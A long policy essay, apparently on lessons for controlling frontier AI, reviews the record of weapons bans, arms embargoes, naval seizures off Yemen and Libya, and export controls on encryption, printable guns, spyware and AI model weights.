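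Attacks on civilian aircraft have been rare since 2003, and most have taken place in war zones. The controls may have helped, but so may better airport security and the difficulty of using an old missile with a dead battery. Of the controls, we can be most confident in crediting the destruction of stocks.

Governments accepted this rule easily because it restricted them little and because every country with an airline had reason to fear terrorists with these missiles. Governments could still buy the missiles for their own armies and sell them to one another. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Western governments sent Ukraine thousands of them without breaking the rule, since the recipient was a government.

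### Armed drones

The United States held back from exporting armed drones because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement about missiles that the G7 countries established in 1987. Like Wassenaar, it is a political commitment.

Members agreed to a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of any unmanned vehicle that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly the capability needed to deliver a crude nuclear warhead. The definition covers missiles and large drones, including the American Reaper, which well exceeds both thresholds.

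The regime had some success with missiles. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing the Condor II ballistic missile with European parts and expertise. Tighter controls and American pressure helped end the project in the early 1990s, when few suppliers could have replaced the Europeans.

The Missile Technology Control Regime did less to limit the spread of armed drones than of missiles. The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain and a few other close allies, but turned down requests from Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Both bought armed drones from China, which is not a member of the regime. One Chinese model, the Wing Loong II, has an advertised payload of 480 kilograms, just under the regime's 500-kilogram threshold. Türkiye is a member, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the regime's strong presumption of denial does not apply. More than 30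 countries have ordered the TB2.

The limit was set with nuclear warheads in mind, but small guided bombs later made it possible to build a useful armed drone far below it. A compute threshold for AI could become outdated in the same way.

American restraint may still have had some effect. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them, which suggests they were a poor substitute for Reapers. But the American government concluded that it was losing sales and influence for little benefit. In 2020 it stopped applying the strong presumption of denial to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and in 2025 it began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

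### Why some rules held better than others

The ratings below are rough judgements, but they help to show where the cases differ.

| Weapon | Military value | Other sellers | Visibility of breaches | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Low for most members, higher near Russia | Few, but easy to make | High once laid | Strong | Stocks and trade shrank, threatened states left |
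| Cluster munitions | High in artillery wars | Several outside the ban | High once used | Strong among members | Members complied, outsiders did not |
| Arms Trade Treaty weapons | High | Many | Low, since governments assess risk in private | Attaches to the buyer | Better laws, unknown effect on sales |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | High, but governments may keep them | Some | Moderate | Strong for sales to armed groups | Many insecure stocks destroyed |
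| Armed drones | High and rising | More each year | High | Weak | New sellers replaced American ones |

Visibility alone did little to restrain states. Drone sales were public, and manufacturers advertised them, but few governments thought buying drones was shameful. Russia's mines in Ukraine are just as visible, and Russia has kept laying them. A visible breach matters when the offender cares what observers think or when observers are prepared to act.

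The number of willing sellers mattered more for limits on spread than for limits on use. American refusals failed to keep armed drones from Jordan because China was ready to sell them, whereas the developers of the Condor missile had few other suppliers. Limits on use also have to restrain states that already have the weapon and need no seller. The mine treaty greatly reduced the trade in mines, but Russia had its own factories and Myanmar's rebels could make their own.

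Much of the compliance probably required little sacrifice. Most members of the mine treaty have no hostile army on their border, and the heaviest users of cluster munitions never joined the convention. The best evidence that these norms did more than reflect existing preferences comes from governments that gave up something they valued, as Finland did with its million mines and the United States did with its export ban. Both changed course when Russia's war made restraint a greater sacrifice, but Finland had kept its commitment for over a decade and the United States for more than three decades.

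Frontier AI is more like drones than mines. It has great commercial and military value, Chinese companies give away strong models, and few people consider owning one shameful. A narrower rule, meant only to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, would be more like the rule on shoulder-fired missiles, because governments could accept it without giving up much. But part of the missile rule's success came from destroying surplus missiles, and a government that paid someone to delete a model could not know whether another copy remained.

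## Whether embargoes and seizures kept weapons from their buyers

The treaty on mines and the rules on drone exports restrain governments that have agreed to them. Embargoes and seizures are harder to make work, because the buyer has agreed to nothing and usually wants the weapons for a war. They can succeed only if most sellers refuse the buyer and somebody catches the smugglers who take over the trade. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how embargoes affect recorded sales, but they know much less about seizures because nobody records the cargoes that get through.

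### Recorded sales to the target

Brzoska (2008), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, analysed 74 embargoes from 1990 to 2005. About 30% of them had a notable effect on the target's arms imports. Embargoes were more effective when many countries took part rather than one, and when the participants tried hard to enforce them. An embargo alone rarely changed the target's policies. Brzoska suggests that governments may count even an embargo that lets some weapons through as a success, because it requires so little of them.

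*Stopping the legal flow of weapons* (Erickson, 2013) compared sales by 22 major exporters to 189 possible buyers from 1981 to 2004, and found that on average exporters sold less to countries under embargo. Britain, Italy and others broke embargoes they had announced when they armed Iraq in the 1980s, but Erickson found that this was not the usual pattern. For small arms, an embargo lowered the chance of a sale between a given exporter and buyer in a given year by about six percentage points, while about a third of the pairs without an embargo traded small arms in any year.

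No institution routinely punished exporters for breaking embargoes, so something else, perhaps concern for their reputation, must have held them back. Erickson's result shows that suppliers mostly obeyed embargoes. It doesn't show whether the targets still got weapons, because she counted only sales that governments had authorised.

Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, estimated that recorded trade in small arms was 33% lower than otherwise expected when the buyer was under an embargo, and 37% lower when it was under an EU embargo. They used customs records for 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017 and a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from factors such as the buyer's wealth, its military spending and whether it is fighting a civil war.

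They found no statistically significant effect for UN embargoes and call them ineffective, which goes further than their data allow. Their central estimate for a UN embargo is a fall of about 21%, and the margin of error runs from a 44% fall to a 10% rise. Most of the buyers under a UN embargo were also under an EU one, which makes the two hard to separate. (UN embargoes cover 1.8% of the observations and EU embargoes 3.7%, but only 4.1% come under any embargo at all, so at least 1.4% must come under both.)

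The 33% may also be too low. The data include only years in which a pair of countries traded some small arms, so an exporter that stopped selling altogether drops out instead of counting as a 100% fall. But customs records leave out smuggled guns, which might have replaced some of the lost trade.

*Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp 2025) combined more than 150 estimates from earlier studies. On average, embargoes had a weak but statistically significant effect on transfers. But comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by many countries substantially reduced deliveries of major weapons, especially in the first year, possibly because buyers need time to find new suppliers. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of chip controls, who count on there being few sellers.

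An embargo also matters less to a target that can do without imports. Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, in *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, studied the 27 mandatory UN embargoes imposed between 1990 and 2006. Yugoslavia had enough factories and stockpiles to supply both its own forces and other embargoed groups. Ammunition is harder to do without, because armies use it up. In some West African wars, seizures of small arms and ammunition coincided with better behaviour by the target, but the fighting resumed after new supplies arrived.

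Governments report too little about what they did for anyone to check these findings against their accounts. According to Vorrath, most UN sanctions regimes call on all member states to report how they carry out the sanctions, but only a minority do, and those report irregularly.

### Deliveries to the country next door

An exporter that can no longer ship weapons to a country at war can ship them to a neighbouring country, and they can then be taken across the border. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, looked for signs of this in SIPRI's records of major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery, from 1960 to 2018.

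A country that borders a war may buy weapons for its own defence whether or not its neighbour is under embargo. Bove and Böhmelt therefore compared two groups of countries that bordered a state in conflict. In the first group, at least one neighbour in conflict was under a mandatory UN or EU embargo, while in the second none was. They then compared how arms imports changed over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

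Suppose, using invented figures, that imports rise from 100 to 190 in countries beside an embargoed war and from 100 to 110 in countries beside other wars. The method attributes the 10% rise to whatever affects both groups and links only the rest to the embargo. The ratio of 190 to 110 is 1.73, so the embargo is associated with a 73% increase.

Bove and Böhmelt estimate that a country's arms imports are about 73% higher when there is a war under an arms embargo in a neighbouring country. This was the case in 753 of their 3,287 yearly observations. The estimate adjusts for the previous year's imports, wealth, population, the country's own wars and several other factors. It comes from a coefficient of 0.546 in a model of the natural logarithm of imports (e^0.546 ≈ 1.73), and their footnote rounds the increase to 70%. The standard error of 0.138 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 32%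 to 126%.

Bove and Böhmelt added 1 to every import figure before taking the logarithm, because some countries import no major weapons in some years and zero has no logarithm. For a country that imports $50 million worth of weapons, the extra dollar makes no practical difference. But when a country goes from importing no weapons to importing some, the percentage increase is undefined, because the starting value is zero. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that when a policy moves some cases from zero to a positive number, the size of the coefficient depends on the unit of measurement.

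The averages that Bove and Böhmelt publish make sense only if they counted imports in single dollars. On that scale, a rise in a country's imports from zero to $1 million adds 13.8 to the logarithm, compared with 0.69 if imports were counted in millions. With dollars, the average would rise by 0.55, the whole reported effect, if one neighbour in 25 made that jump and the others' imports stayed the same. This is an extreme case, but the coefficient is better evidence that neighbours' imports rose than of how much they rose. Chen and Roth suggest expressing the change in average imports as a percentage of the average, which gives the same answer in any unit.

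Bove and Böhmelt also followed individual exporters. Direct sales to the embargoed state fell, and the exporters that sold less to it sold more to its neighbours. Those weapons may have been passed on to the embargoed state, but Bove and Böhmelt say they have no direct evidence of smuggling. A neighbour might buy weapons because it takes the embargo as a sign that the war will get worse. An exporter that has lost one customer might also offer the unsold weapons to a neighbouring state, which then keeps them.

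They tested the first of these explanations by checking whether countries beside an embargoed state got into more wars with other states, and found they did not. This is a weak test, since a government can buy weapons out of fear without ever fighting. They also found evidence of the pattern only where the neighbour and the embargoed state were not hostile. This is stronger evidence, because a government arming out of fear would worry most about an enemy, whereas smuggling usually needs a friend across the border.

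Baronchelli and colleagues found no such increase for small arms, which is odd because rifles are much easier to smuggle than tanks. Their estimate is close to zero, and its margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 7% for each embargoed neighbour. Bove and Böhmelt report that their result also holds for the number of small-arms deals. Both could be right, because the two studies compare different groups of countries, and one measures the value of trade while the other counts deals. In 2005 the UN said that two neighbours of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, were routinely breaking the embargo on it, which both denied.

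The Security Council has occasionally punished a state for supplying fighters in a neighbouring war. In 2001 it put Liberia itself under embargo for supplying rebels in Sierra Leone, which Fruchart and colleagues regard as a precedent. But the neighbours are often the governments whose help the Council needs most, and some of them favour one side in the war.

### When a navy may board a ship

In December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra intercepted the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. American intelligence had tracked the ship from North Korea. It was flying no flag, and when it refused to stop, the Spaniards fired warning shots and landed troops from a helicopter. Under sacks of cement they found 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads. Two days later the United States let the ship continue to Yemen, whose government had bought the missiles.

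Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent on only a few grounds, which include suspected piracy, slave trading and statelessness but not carrying weapons. The So San flew no flag, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was stateless, although it turned out to be registered in Cambodia.

The right to search a ship does not include the right to keep its cargo unless some law makes the cargo illegal. In 2002, no treaty prohibited North Korea from selling Scuds or Yemen from buying them, and the White House spokesman said there was "no clear authority to seize" the missiles. Washington also had a political reason to let Yemen have the missiles, because Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda.

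Some of the So San's missiles, sold lawfully to a friendly government, may have armed that government's enemies 12 years later. When the Houthis took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, they captured the army's missile stocks, mainly Soviet-era and North Korean Scuds, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. The Houthis had probably used all the captured missiles by the middle of 2017.

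President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, five months after the So San's release. More than 100 states have since endorsed it, though not China. Members promise to use the powers they already have, such as searching ships in their own ports and considering quickly whether to let another navy search a ship under their flag. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters, and it gives nobody a new right to board ships. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them, so it doesn't apply to a shipment of rifles.

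The United States also signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest shipping registers. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers may assume consent if Liberia does not answer a boarding request within two hours. This removes much of the delay in boarding ships on a cooperative register, but it doesn't help with a ship registered in a country that wants the cargo to arrive.

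The best-known seizure from the early years took place in October 2003 without a boarding at sea. The German owner of the BBC China agreed to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya's nuclear programme. American officials have disagreed about whether the Initiative deserves the credit. The main legal change for cargoes like the So San's came in 2006, when the Security Council banned North Korea from exporting missiles.

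The Council can also authorise boardings itself, but often authorises only narrower measures. Its 2015 resolution on Yemen banned arms supplies to the Houthis, called on states to inspect suspicious cargo in their own territory and ports, and required them to seize any banned weapons they found. It did not allow navies to board foreign ships on the high seas without consent. But many of the smugglers' dhows have no flag or papers, so a navy can board them as stateless.

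### Yemen

Yemen is probably the best test of interdiction, because by 2024 warships from more than 15 countries were patrolling the Red Sea. A UN team in Djibouti inspected cargo ships bound for Houthi ports, and Yemeni forces ran checkpoints on the roads. Yet the Houthis, whose most advanced weapons in 2014 were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, were firing missiles and drones at Israel within about ten years.

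Investigators examine wreckage and captured cargoes to find out where such weapons came from. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, photographs the marks and serial numbers on each part, asks the manufacturer who first bought it, and then asks that buyer where it went. In 2017 it reported that an attack drone the Houthis had presented as their own design matched an Iranian model. A gyroscope inside the drone had the same style of serial number as a gyroscope from an Iranian drone recovered in Iraq.

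The UN's Panel of Experts on Yemen came to a similar conclusion about larger weapons. It examined the remains of ballistic missiles that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia in 2017, and reported in January 2018 that they were of Iranian origin and that Iran had failed to prevent their supply. Iran denied supplying them. The Panel thought the missiles had probably arrived in pieces for Houthi engineers to assemble. In October 2024 it described the equipment, technology and training that the Houthis had received from outside as unprecedented in scale.

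This kind of tracing can identify a supplier long after the weapons have arrived, which helps governments impose sanctions or close a loophole but does not stop the delivery.

The Century Foundation's researchers built a database of almost 140 seizures on land and at sea, covering more than 370 types of item or batches of goods. It shows a large shift from finished weapons to parts and materials. In 2020 about 35% of recorded seizures were of components and raw materials, mainly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025 more than 80% of the items were materials for making arms. China's share of the items seized rose from 5% between 2015 and 2018 to 35% between 2021 and 2025, while the share from Iran, the largest source in the earlier period, fell from 37.5% to 21%.

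Seized goods are not a random sample of smuggled goods, so the real shift may have been smaller. Many of the parts seized in 2025, for instance, came from containers that shippers had redirected to the port of Aden, which the government controls. But other evidence supports the trend. From about 2020, arms experts noticed that some Houthi missiles and drones were more crudely built than earlier Iranian ones, as one would expect if they were assembled locally. Satellites also recorded more light at night around suspected workshops in the north.

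Parts are harder to intercept than missiles because customs officers can't always tell what they are for. A small engine could be for a drone or a water pump. The Century Foundation describes a container of drone parts that a front company had bought from several Chinese manufacturers and declared as "industrial equipment". Aden's customs service often lacks the expertise to identify the important components. Lawyers have also sued the Yemeni government to make it release seized containers of drone parts and chemicals for rocket fuel.

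The Houthis produce missile bodies, fuel and explosives themselves, but still depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. The cargo of the dhow whose capture CENTCOM announced in July 2025 gives an idea of what they need. Its 750 tons of munitions and hardware included at least six complete anti-ship cruise missiles, more than 50 of the seekers that guide missiles to their targets, over a hundred drone engines and 800 bags of fertiliser for making propellant. The dhow was sailing from Djibouti, although American patrols concentrate on boats coming from Iran.

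Navies have caught very few missile motors, even though motors are large, heavy and hard to make, which should make them a good target for an embargo. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but The Century Foundation knows of only five captured motors, all from a dhow that the US Navy boarded off Somalia in January 2024. Two American commandos drowned during that boarding. No one has intercepted a motor for the longer-range solid-fuel missiles. Some experts think the motors came in shipping containers, and others suspect Iranian cargo ships that sailed straight to Houthi ports. At least five such ships made the trip between October 2023 and May 2024 without submitting to the UN inspection in Djibouti.

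The UN inspectors could do nothing about those ships because they have no power to stop anyone. Shipping companies had cooperated mainly because the Saudi navy might otherwise turn them back. After Saudi Arabia agreed to a truce with the Houthis in 2022 and relaxed its checks, the companies had less reason to cooperate with the inspections. Several European and American officers told the researchers that their ships in the Red Sea had no mandate to look for smugglers, since their task was to protect merchant shipping from attack.

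Interdiction worked better when local forces cooperated. Yemeni officers regard 2018 to 2020 as the high point, when the government side held more of the important roads and the Saudi-led coalition tightly controlled access to Houthi ports. In the desert district of al-Abr, where several smuggling routes meet, soldiers who lacked the resources to stop trucks themselves used to warn colleagues in neighbouring Marib, who made several large seizures. Then a reshuffle replaced officers who knew each other, and the soldiers went unpaid for up to six months at a time, which made them easier to bribe. Local notables with ties to the Houthis also intervened to get captured drivers and cargoes released, and the army could not risk offending them.

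There are some signs that seizures hurt Iran and the Houthis. The Century Foundation estimates that a typical seizure of small arms at sea costs Iran around $1 million. The Houthis also paused their attacks on shipping several times in 2024, for 7 to 11 days at a time, and the researchers think it very likely that the group had run out of weapons. That is possible, but the Houthis might have stopped to repair launchers, to wait for targets, or because air strikes had destroyed their stores. A loss of $1 million is also small for a government whose missiles have helped the Houthis shoot down as many as 25 American drones, together worth more than $750 million.

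The seizures have continued this year. In July a pro-government force stopped a boat in the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Aldroubi (2026), in *Dramatic speedboat raid in Bab Al Mandeb strait halts weapons shipment*, reported that attempts to smuggle in drone and missile components were increasing. Mostafa (2026), in *Yemeni forces intercept Houthi weapons being smuggled from coast*, reported that in October the authorities in Shabwa province announced they had captured another shipment for the Houthis, days after a missile attack on a security camp killed 77 people.

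### Libya

European navies off Libya had the legal authority that navies off Yemen lacked. A Security Council resolution of June 2016 allowed them to inspect ships on the high seas if they had reasonable grounds to think the ships were breaking the arms embargo. They first had to make good-faith efforts to get the flag state's consent. The EU's current operation, Irini, began in March 2020.

By then several governments were openly arming the two sides in Libya's civil war. Türkiye supported the government in Tripoli, and the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Russia supported its rival in the east. In January 2020 all four had attended a conference in Berlin, which Vorrath describes as a response to the escalation and this outside support, and had promised to respect the embargo. Within about a week, the UN mission in Libya reported new deliveries by some of the governments that had made the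 promise.

In its first three years, Irini hailed thousands of merchant ships by radio and diverted three. One carried jet fuel to eastern Libya, and the other two carried vehicles suitable for military use. In November 2020, German troops boarded the Roseline A, a Turkish container ship, after waiting several hours for an answer from Ankara. Türkiye objected, and the Germans broke off the search and left. They had found nothing illegal by then. Earlier that year, Turkish warships escorting a suspect freighter had kept an Irini frigate from inspecting it.

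The resolution might have allowed a bolder navy to go ahead with the search. But the Germans would have been using force against a ship from a fellow NATO member, and no EU government wanted to do that when it was unsure what the ship was carrying. Legal authority made it easier to board ships whose owners or flag states had little reason to resist, but it helped much less with ships that a powerful government protected.

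A naval operation also could not search aircraft, and much of the support for eastern Libya arrived on cargo planes from the Emirates and Russia. Weapons could also cross the land border with Egypt. Türkiye, which sent more by sea, complained that Irini was biased against Tripoli. An embargo that blocks only one side's supply route can shift the balance of a war even if the patrols are fair. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya called the arms embargo "totally ineffective".

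### The missing total

Measuring how well seizures work requires knowing how many shipments got through, which smugglers do their best to hide. A navy that seizes ten boatloads of weapons in a year has stopped most of the trade if smugglers sent 12, but only 5% of it if they sent 200. If the navy seizes 20 the following year, its patrols may have improved, but smugglers may equally have doubled their shipments or moved to a route that the navy happened to be watching.

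Yemen's figures show that seizure counts can be misleading. Seizures by Yemeni forces in contested areas dropped sharply between 2020 and 2022, mostly because the forces opposed to the Houthis were fighting among themselves. Seizures rose in 2025, after American sanctions and Israeli strikes on Houthi ports pushed container traffic towards Aden, where officials were also searching harder. The Century Foundation's other evidence suggests that smuggling rose steeply after the 2022 truce, peaked in 2023 and then stayed high, rather than collapsing and reviving as the seizure totals alone might imply.

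Random searches would give a better estimate of how many containers hold weapons. If inspectors opened 5% of all containers, chosen at random, and found weapons in four, they could estimate that about 80 held weapons. But navies and customs services follow tips, as they should if they want to catch smugglers, so their results mainly show how good the tips are. In 2023 the Yemeni government and the Saudi-led coalition asked the UN team in Djibouti to inspect about half the ships and containers bound for Houthi ports. The government and the coalition don't explain how they choose which ones to inspect, so even the UN does not know how much smuggling its inspections deter.

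Captured crews occasionally reveal something about how much got through earlier. Yemeni officials say that the crew of the 750-ton dhow, which was carrying the largest seized shipment of Iranian arms on record, admitted to making the same journey 12 times in the previous 18 months. If each trip carried a similar load, the seizure stopped one delivery in 13, or about 8% of what this boat alone had tried to bring in. But the crew were prisoners when they said this, and the earlier loads may have been smaller or even legal.

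Navies have captured between 40,000 and 50,000 rifles, rocket launchers and other weapons on their way to Houthi territory since 2015, but the seizures do not seem to have caused a shortage there. The Houthis reportedly have so many weapons to spare that they sell them in Somalia. In 2021 researchers in Somalia found two rifles with serial numbers close to those in a batch that the US Navy had seized that May.

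Fired weapons are the easiest to count. If at least 200 of the Houthis' ballistic missiles had smuggled motors, the five captured motors were at most one in 41 of all those smuggled, or 2.4%. The share could be higher if more of the early missiles came from the Yemeni army's old stocks, or lower if the Houthis have many more in storage. This method gives only a rough measure of an embargo, and only after the weapons have done their damage. But nobody can do even that for smuggled rifles or AI chips, which can stay in use for years without leaving wreckage to count.

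## What happened when states tried to control code and designs

A missile motor has to travel by boat, truck or shipping container, where a patrol might find it. Governments have also tried to control encryption programs, gun designs, hacking tools and, since 2025, AI models, all of which anyone can send over the internet. Lambert's claim that nobody can effectively ban digital products fits some of these cases much better than others.

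### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States listed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. The aim was to stop foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from hiding their messages, according to a State Department official quoted in the federal appeals court opinion *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999).

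In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charging him in January 1996, when PGP was already in use all over the world.

The rules covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper, so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped thousands of printed pages of source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program. Officials had anticipated this loophole and, as the Ninth Circuit noted, had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

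Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had written a paper, a program, and instructions that set out the program in English. The department replied that all three needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the instructions.

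In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a form of censorship before publication that American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision. The ruling never became binding precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it for a rehearing, and that the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Bernstein continued his case and lost in 2003 for lack of standing. A different appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

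While the lawyers argued, cheap computers were making the rules untenable. For most of the 1990s, exporters could sell encryption fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find a key using about 120 workstations, and by early 1997 a Berkeley student with about 250 needed only three and a half hours. The government began to allow 56-bit keys, which are 65,536 times as hard to guess. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that took 56 hours to find one. Using a longer key takes almost no extra computing, so the limit mostly made American products worse.

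Commercial demand probably did the most to end the controls. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales. Foreign competitors did not need American code, because academics had published the main ideas in the 1970s. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government relaxed the controls in stages, with early exceptions for banks, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review.

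The government first relaxed its export controls on encryption before any appeals court had ruled, so free-speech law explains less of the change than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. It may explain why the government also let people post source code online if they notified officials, a concession that mattered a great deal to academics.

The controls had some effect while they lasted. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so millions of foreigners had browsers with weak encryption. But a terrorist who cared about secrecy could download PGP, so the controls worked mainly on people the government was less worried about. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

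### Printable guns

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an arms export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

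Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case went on. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before it was due to take effect, although the group had already posted some files. The government moved the files from the State Department's controls to the Commerce Department's, and in 2021 an appeals court allowed the transfer. Since then, anyone in the United States has needed a licence to post a file online if a printer or computer-controlled mill can use it directly to make a frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun. New Jersey has also made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. The Liberator files have been available somewhere online throughout.

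Few known attackers have used printed guns, though the designs have improved. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He had homemade guns, some with printed parts, that kept jamming. The following year a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that needs no regulated gun parts. Some resistance fighters in Myanmar made FGC-9s after the 2021 coup, but reportedly put them aside once they captured better rifles. Police said the man charged with killing a health-insurance executive in New York in December 2024 had a partly printed pistol.

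American police recovered 1,629 suspected homemade guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to federal tracing figures. Many came from kits of nearly finished parts, and the totals do not separate these from printed guns. Kits have to come from sellers, whom the government can regulate. The federal government responded in 2022 by requiring serial numbers and background checks for many kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025.

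The modest use of printed guns is poor evidence that the 2013 order worked. In the United States, a criminal can usually get a better gun with less effort. Elsewhere, someone with the files still needs ammunition, a usable barrel and some skill. These obstacles would exist even without controls on the files.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that replaced CoCom, added entries on "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, including some that faced Arab Spring uprisings. The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver and control spyware, and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware that ends up on a victim's phone.

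Security researchers objected that the last category described their own work. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to show the software's maker, who may be in another country, how an attack would work. Read literally, the entry could require an export licence for that explanation. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the listing in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

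The United States dropped its draft and asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 they exempted the exchange of information needed to report flaws or respond to attacks. They also reworded the software entry to refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it. The entry still covers tools that generate or deliver intrusion software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing. The drafters had defined the controlled item by its technique, which attackers and defenders both use. The exemptions also depend on purpose, which is harder for a licensing officer to check.

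Spyware should be easier to control than encryption code. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws it uses, so a customer cannot rely on one copy for long and depends on the vendor for new attacks. Governments can pressure vendors. Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, in 2016, and the United States restricted exports to the Israeli company NSO Group in 2021.

But the buyers are mostly governments, and exporting states have often approved the sales. Israel, which applies the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed NSO to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and opponents. The Arms Trade Treaty has the same weakness, because it lets the exporting government judge its own sales.

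Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on norms for sellers and buyers of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments supported a voluntary code of practice under which they would oversee their own use of these tools, regulate vendors and consider a vendor's record before buying. Israel was not among the first supporters. The code has no penalties and is too recent to have much of a record.

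### American controls on AI models

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the targets as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not released the weights. Exporters needed a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The administration also claimed authority over weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips.

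The rule controlled the file containing a model's weights but largely did not restrict use of the model. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), permitted customers to use a model over the internet and exempted "intentional publication of model weights". To prevent theft, they required operators to restrict access to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface if data could leave a system fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about half a megabit per second.

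Nobody had to comply with the licence requirements for weights, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before they were due to apply, that it would not enforce them. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to a decision by Congress's auditors, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), although many accounts call the announcement a repeal. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a control on weights can work.

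By November the government had already used export law against AI models in a different way. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models without a licence. The models were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version available to only a few customers. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

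The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers, reportedly from Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

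The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. To reach foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country.

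Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

In practice the order applied to both the weights and access to the models, but the legal case for controlling the weights is much stronger. Weights are plainly technology, so sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign employee could be an export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, and Harvard Law Review doubts that answering their questions releases any technology. BIS had earlier said that potential access is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export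 rule also exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

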